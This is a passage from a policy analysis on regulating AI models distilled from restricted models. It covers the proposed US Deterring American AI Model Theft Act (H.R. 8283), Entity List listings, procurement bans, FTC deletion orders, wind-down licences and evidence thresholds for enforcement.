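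The two effects are also hard to separate in principle. A developer that can't collect good answers can try to compensate with more reinforcement learning, but that takes more computing power, which a chip rule makes harder to get. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo, recommends that the US government supplement NSTM-4 with measures that address the link between distillation and chip access.

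Neither measure stops a developer from using what it already has. On 23 November, Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Developers that saved American models' answers before the safeguards improved can also keep training on them, and that training will not appear in account records.

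## Acting against a descendant, its maker and its users

Once a regulator has good evidence that C learned from A, it can act against C or against the company that made C. An order against C can apply no matter who sells it, but enforcers have to recognise C even when someone renames or modifies it. A penalty on the company requires no model testing, but it leaves everyone else free to use C. The choice is also affected by whether the evidence comes from account records, which identify organisations, or from weight tests, which identify models.

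### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced on 15 April as H.R. 8283, is the main American proposal and targets organisations. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the number, coordination and timing of the queries.

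That definition fits the evidence American companies already have. Account records could support a finding even if nobody knew which student model, if any, was trained on the answers.

As introduced, the bill has four stages:

1. **Assessment.** Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of State would determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks and which had supplied fraudulent accounts. Congress would get a report 30 days later and annual updates for three years.
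2. **Public list.** The State Department would name those found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It could not reveal a model owner's confidential information without permission.
3. **Entity List referral.** A committee of government agencies would vote on adding attackers, account suppliers and their affiliates (at 50% ownership or more) to the Entity List. US suppliers need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on that list.
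4. **Optional sanctions.** The President could block the property of these entities under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which would bar Americans from most dealings with them.

The third stage has a gap. The vote covers attacks that happen after the assessment is complete, but the vote is due only 30 days after the assessment's deadline. Read literally, the bill would expose the companies behind the 2026 campaigns to sanctions without requiring a vote on adding them to the Entity List.

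Just Security defends making sanctions optional because this gives the president bargaining power. The president could offer to postpone them if a developer abandons its fraudulent accounts and makes verifiable commitments. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorses the bill and says it would close a loophole that China uses to get around chip controls. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation agrees that existing law is probably inadequate, but wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

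The bill would not work as an origin rule. It protects only closed models with American owners, and it exempts any training that the owner permits. Querying A would not count as an attack by C's developer under the bill, because A's owner is foreign and may also welcome the business. The bill also does not prohibit anyone from selling or using a student model. A drafter of an origin rule could borrow the bill's regular assessments and public list, but the definition of an attack would have to depend on A's restricted status, regardless of what A's owner allows.

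The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April, unanimously according to the Center for Data Innovation, but it had not become law by early December. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to that package. All three concern chips or chipmaking equipment, and H.R. 8283 is not among them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a separate bill from October has support from both parties and calls only for federal guidance on distillation and meetings with industry.

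### DeepSeek's near-listing

The United States does not appear to have put any developer on the Entity List for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing as of mid-October, and Hansen was still calling for one a month later.

DeepSeek came close to being added to the US Entity List for another reason. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reports that the reason was support for China's military and intelligence operations. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that committee approval normally leads to a listing.

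The delay was part of a wider pause. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, quotes an American researcher who said that the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by urging Washington to stop politicising trade and technology.

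H.R. 8283 might not prevent another delay like this one, because it requires a vote and DeepSeek's case stalled after the vote. An agreement could set a date on which a listing takes effect unless a senior official publishes reasons for stopping it. That would make a listing harder to trade away in negotiations, though some governments will want to keep that option.

Even a completed listing would do little to keep a model out of a market. The Entity List limits what US suppliers may send to a company, but it generally doesn't stop Americans from downloading the company's models. If C's maker were listed, it might struggle to buy chips for its next model while C stayed on sale. Blocking sanctions would do more, but they need a legal basis. IAPS suggests the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which authorises sanctions for trade-secret theft. But it is unclear whether a model's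 answers count as trade secrets, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* points out.

### Companies outside the penalty

Critics of company penalties point to the cascade described in the first section, in which a few laboratories extract abilities and others pick them up from open-weight releases. If C's maker publishes C's weights and a regulator then sanctions it, E's developer can still download C and distil it. The 50% ownership test in H.R. 8283 would cover a subsidiary set up to carry on the work, but E's developer may have no link to C's maker.

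I'd be wrong to suppose that company penalties are therefore pointless.

Stopping the few developers that collect answers on a large scale also cuts off the supply to everyone who later copies from them. A penalty can affect a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in member states, if it still needs chips or banking services from those states. But a penalty cannot undo the spread of abilities that others have already copied, so an agreement meant to keep C and E out of its markets also needs remedies that apply to the models.

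### Public purchasing

Governments can most easily refuse a model when they are the customer. Zhou describes two American proposals from 2026. One, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models. Under the Act, if Moonshot counted as such an entity, Harvey could not sell federal agencies a product that runs on Tenet.

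The Senate's version of the defence bill would go further for the Defense Department. Section 1651 covers models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as well as "derivative models" substantially derived from those models through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. That wording covers B and could cover C. Anyone who copies the wording has to decide what "substantially" means, since the teacher accounts for only a tiny share of most distilled students' compute or training data. A low threshold could stop the Pentagon from buying an American model such as Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained partly on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

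A purchasing rule is relatively easy to enforce because the seller wants the contract. The purchasing agency can require a declaration of the model's lineage and reject any seller that can't provide one. If the agency rejects a seller by mistake, the seller loses that contract but can still serve its other customers.

### Import bans and hosting sites

Import bans work badly for files, which don't pass through customs. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, a US federal appeals court held that the International Trade Commission's power over imported "articles" did not cover electronic transmissions. An origin rule should instead prohibit offering a restricted model, or access to it, to customers in a member state. Regulators could enforce that against local sellers, app stores and payment companies.

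They could also order hosting sites to remove a model's weights. A site can block exact copies by their hash, but changing one weight defeats that check. The weight tests described earlier would catch most quantised and lightly fine-tuned copies, but they would also flag some unrelated models. The site should therefore let the uploader reply before it removes anything.

### Deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz, to delete algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete models "developed in whole or in part" using its customers' biometric information. A 2022 order used similar wording for models that WW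 International, formerly Weight Watchers, had built on children's data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete algorithms developed from its facial-recognition images and to tell third parties to do the same.

The words "in part" matter most for an origin rule. Everalbum had mixed its customers' photos with public datasets, but because of those words the Commission did not have to work out how much the photos had contributed. A similar order could cover C without anyone measuring what it gained from A.

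It is less clear whether these orders would cover a student model. A developer could argue that a model trained only on Everalbum's outputs was not "developed using" anyone's photos. "Originated from" is broader and would fit that model better. No court has tested either phrase on distillation. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case, and the other three companies settled. The Commission accused these companies of wrongdoing, so the orders are a better precedent for acting against C's developer than D's, which used a public dataset in good faith.

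An order to delete C should also cover its checkpoints, its quantised copies and the file of A's answers. Otherwise the developer could fine-tune the same base again in a day. The regulator should keep a sealed copy of C, because inspectors will need its weights to recognise a successor.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A deletion order binds the people it names. Once C's weights are public, copies may be on thousands of machines whose owners the regulator can't identify, and a copy can run without an internet connection. A half-terabyte model takes about 67 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second, so people could quickly redistribute it from a single surviving copy.

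Meta's experience with Llama shows how little control a developer keeps over the use of its model. The Next Web reports that researchers with links to the Chinese military fine-tuned a Llama model on military data to make ChatBIT, an intelligence tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no technical means of preventing it.

After a model is published, a regulator can still make it harder to sell, host or build a business on. These restrictions may be enough to deny its maker a market, since large customers usually obey the law. They won't keep a dangerous ability from someone determined to use it, so regulators have to decide what to do about dangerous models before they are released.

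### Firms that built on B or C

Suppose a firm in a member state builds a contract-review product on B, and the regulator then lists B as restricted. The firm may have believed the developer's claim that B was trained from scratch. An immediate ban would leave the firm's customers without a service, although neither they nor the firm did anything wrong.

Just Security recommends wind-down periods and general licences to limit this kind of disruption. A wind-down period lets existing users keep using a model for a fixed time while they switch to another. A general licence permits a class of activity for anyone who meets its conditions, while a specific licence covers a single applicant, such as a hospital that needs longer to test a replacement. For B, a general licence might let firms serve existing customers for six months if they register, take on no new customers and don't pass on the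 weights.

Such a licence barely weakens a market-denial policy if the firm downloaded B for free. If the firm pays B's maker, the licence could require the firm to stop paying or to put the money in a blocked account. If B is dangerous, the regulator may have to end some uses at once and allow only those it has tested.

Replacing the model may take little computing. The firm can fine-tune a permitted base on its original examples, though it will have to test the product again. Training the replacement on B's saved answers would make it a student of B and put it under the same restriction. The licence should state this, but it could still let the firm compare the two models' answers during testing.

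Restrictions on a developer also burden cloud and hosting companies. According to Just Security, an Entity List designation would require cloud providers, API resellers and model platforms to run checks if they do business with a listed developer. Blocking sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licences. A cloud company usually knows who its customer is, but it may not know which model the customer runs. Its duties should be limited to checking customers against the list and acting on specific notices, because inspecting every customer's files would expose a great deal of unrelated business data.

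The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $35 million by 2031 and the private sector well below $214 million a year, because the bill would affect few people or entities. But the private cost depends on who is sanctioned. Sanctions on a small account reseller would hardly affect American firms, while sanctions on Alibaba could affect every firm that has built a product on Qwen. Some firms may drop Chinese models before any rule requires it, as Zhou suggests for those that sell to federal agencies.

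### Matching the consequence to the evidence

How sure a regulator has to be depends on the harm a mistake would do. Let E be the harm of acting against an innocent developer, and M the harm of failing to act against a real descendant. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the probability of descent is above

E / (E + M)

If a wrongful sales ban does nine times as much harm as leaving a real descendant on sale, the regulator needs to be more than 90% sure that the model is a descendant. A confidential request for records does far less damage. If a mistaken request does one-nineteenth as much harm as a missed descendant, 5% is enough. Although nobody can measure these harms precisely, the formula shows why weak evidence can justify a request for records but not a ban. The threshold also falls when the model is more dangerous. If leaving the descendant on sale did ten times as much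 harm as in the first example, the threshold would fall from 90% to about 47%, which could justify suspending sales while the regulator tests the model.

The table covers cases where the regulator has only one kind of evidence. Two independent kinds together can justify more than either would alone. If a developer fails to produce records it is required to keep, that can also count against it.

| Evidence | Consequence it could justify | Reason |
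|---|---|---|
| Admission by the developer that it trained on A | Listing the model, a sales ban and a deletion order; a penalty if the developer knew that A was restricted | Developers rarely admit to something false that costs them a market. A model's own claim about its identity doesn't count, nor does an admission that web data contained some of A's text. |
| Weight match, with a common ancestor ruled out | A sales ban, removal from hosting sites and a wind-down period for users | Error is unlikely after a second test, but a ban could still ruin a firm that downloaded a mislabelled copy. A fine needs separate proof of what the firm knew. |
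| Behavioural match | A confidential request for records, or an inspection | False matches are common in a broad search. A request costs an innocent developer some time, while a ban or a public accusation could cost it its customers. |
| Account records | Closing accounts, inspecting training files, and penalties for false identities if the records prove who used them | The records can show who collected answers but usually not which model trained on them. A sales ban could hit a model that never used the answers, and resellers' mixed traffic could implicate the wrong company. |
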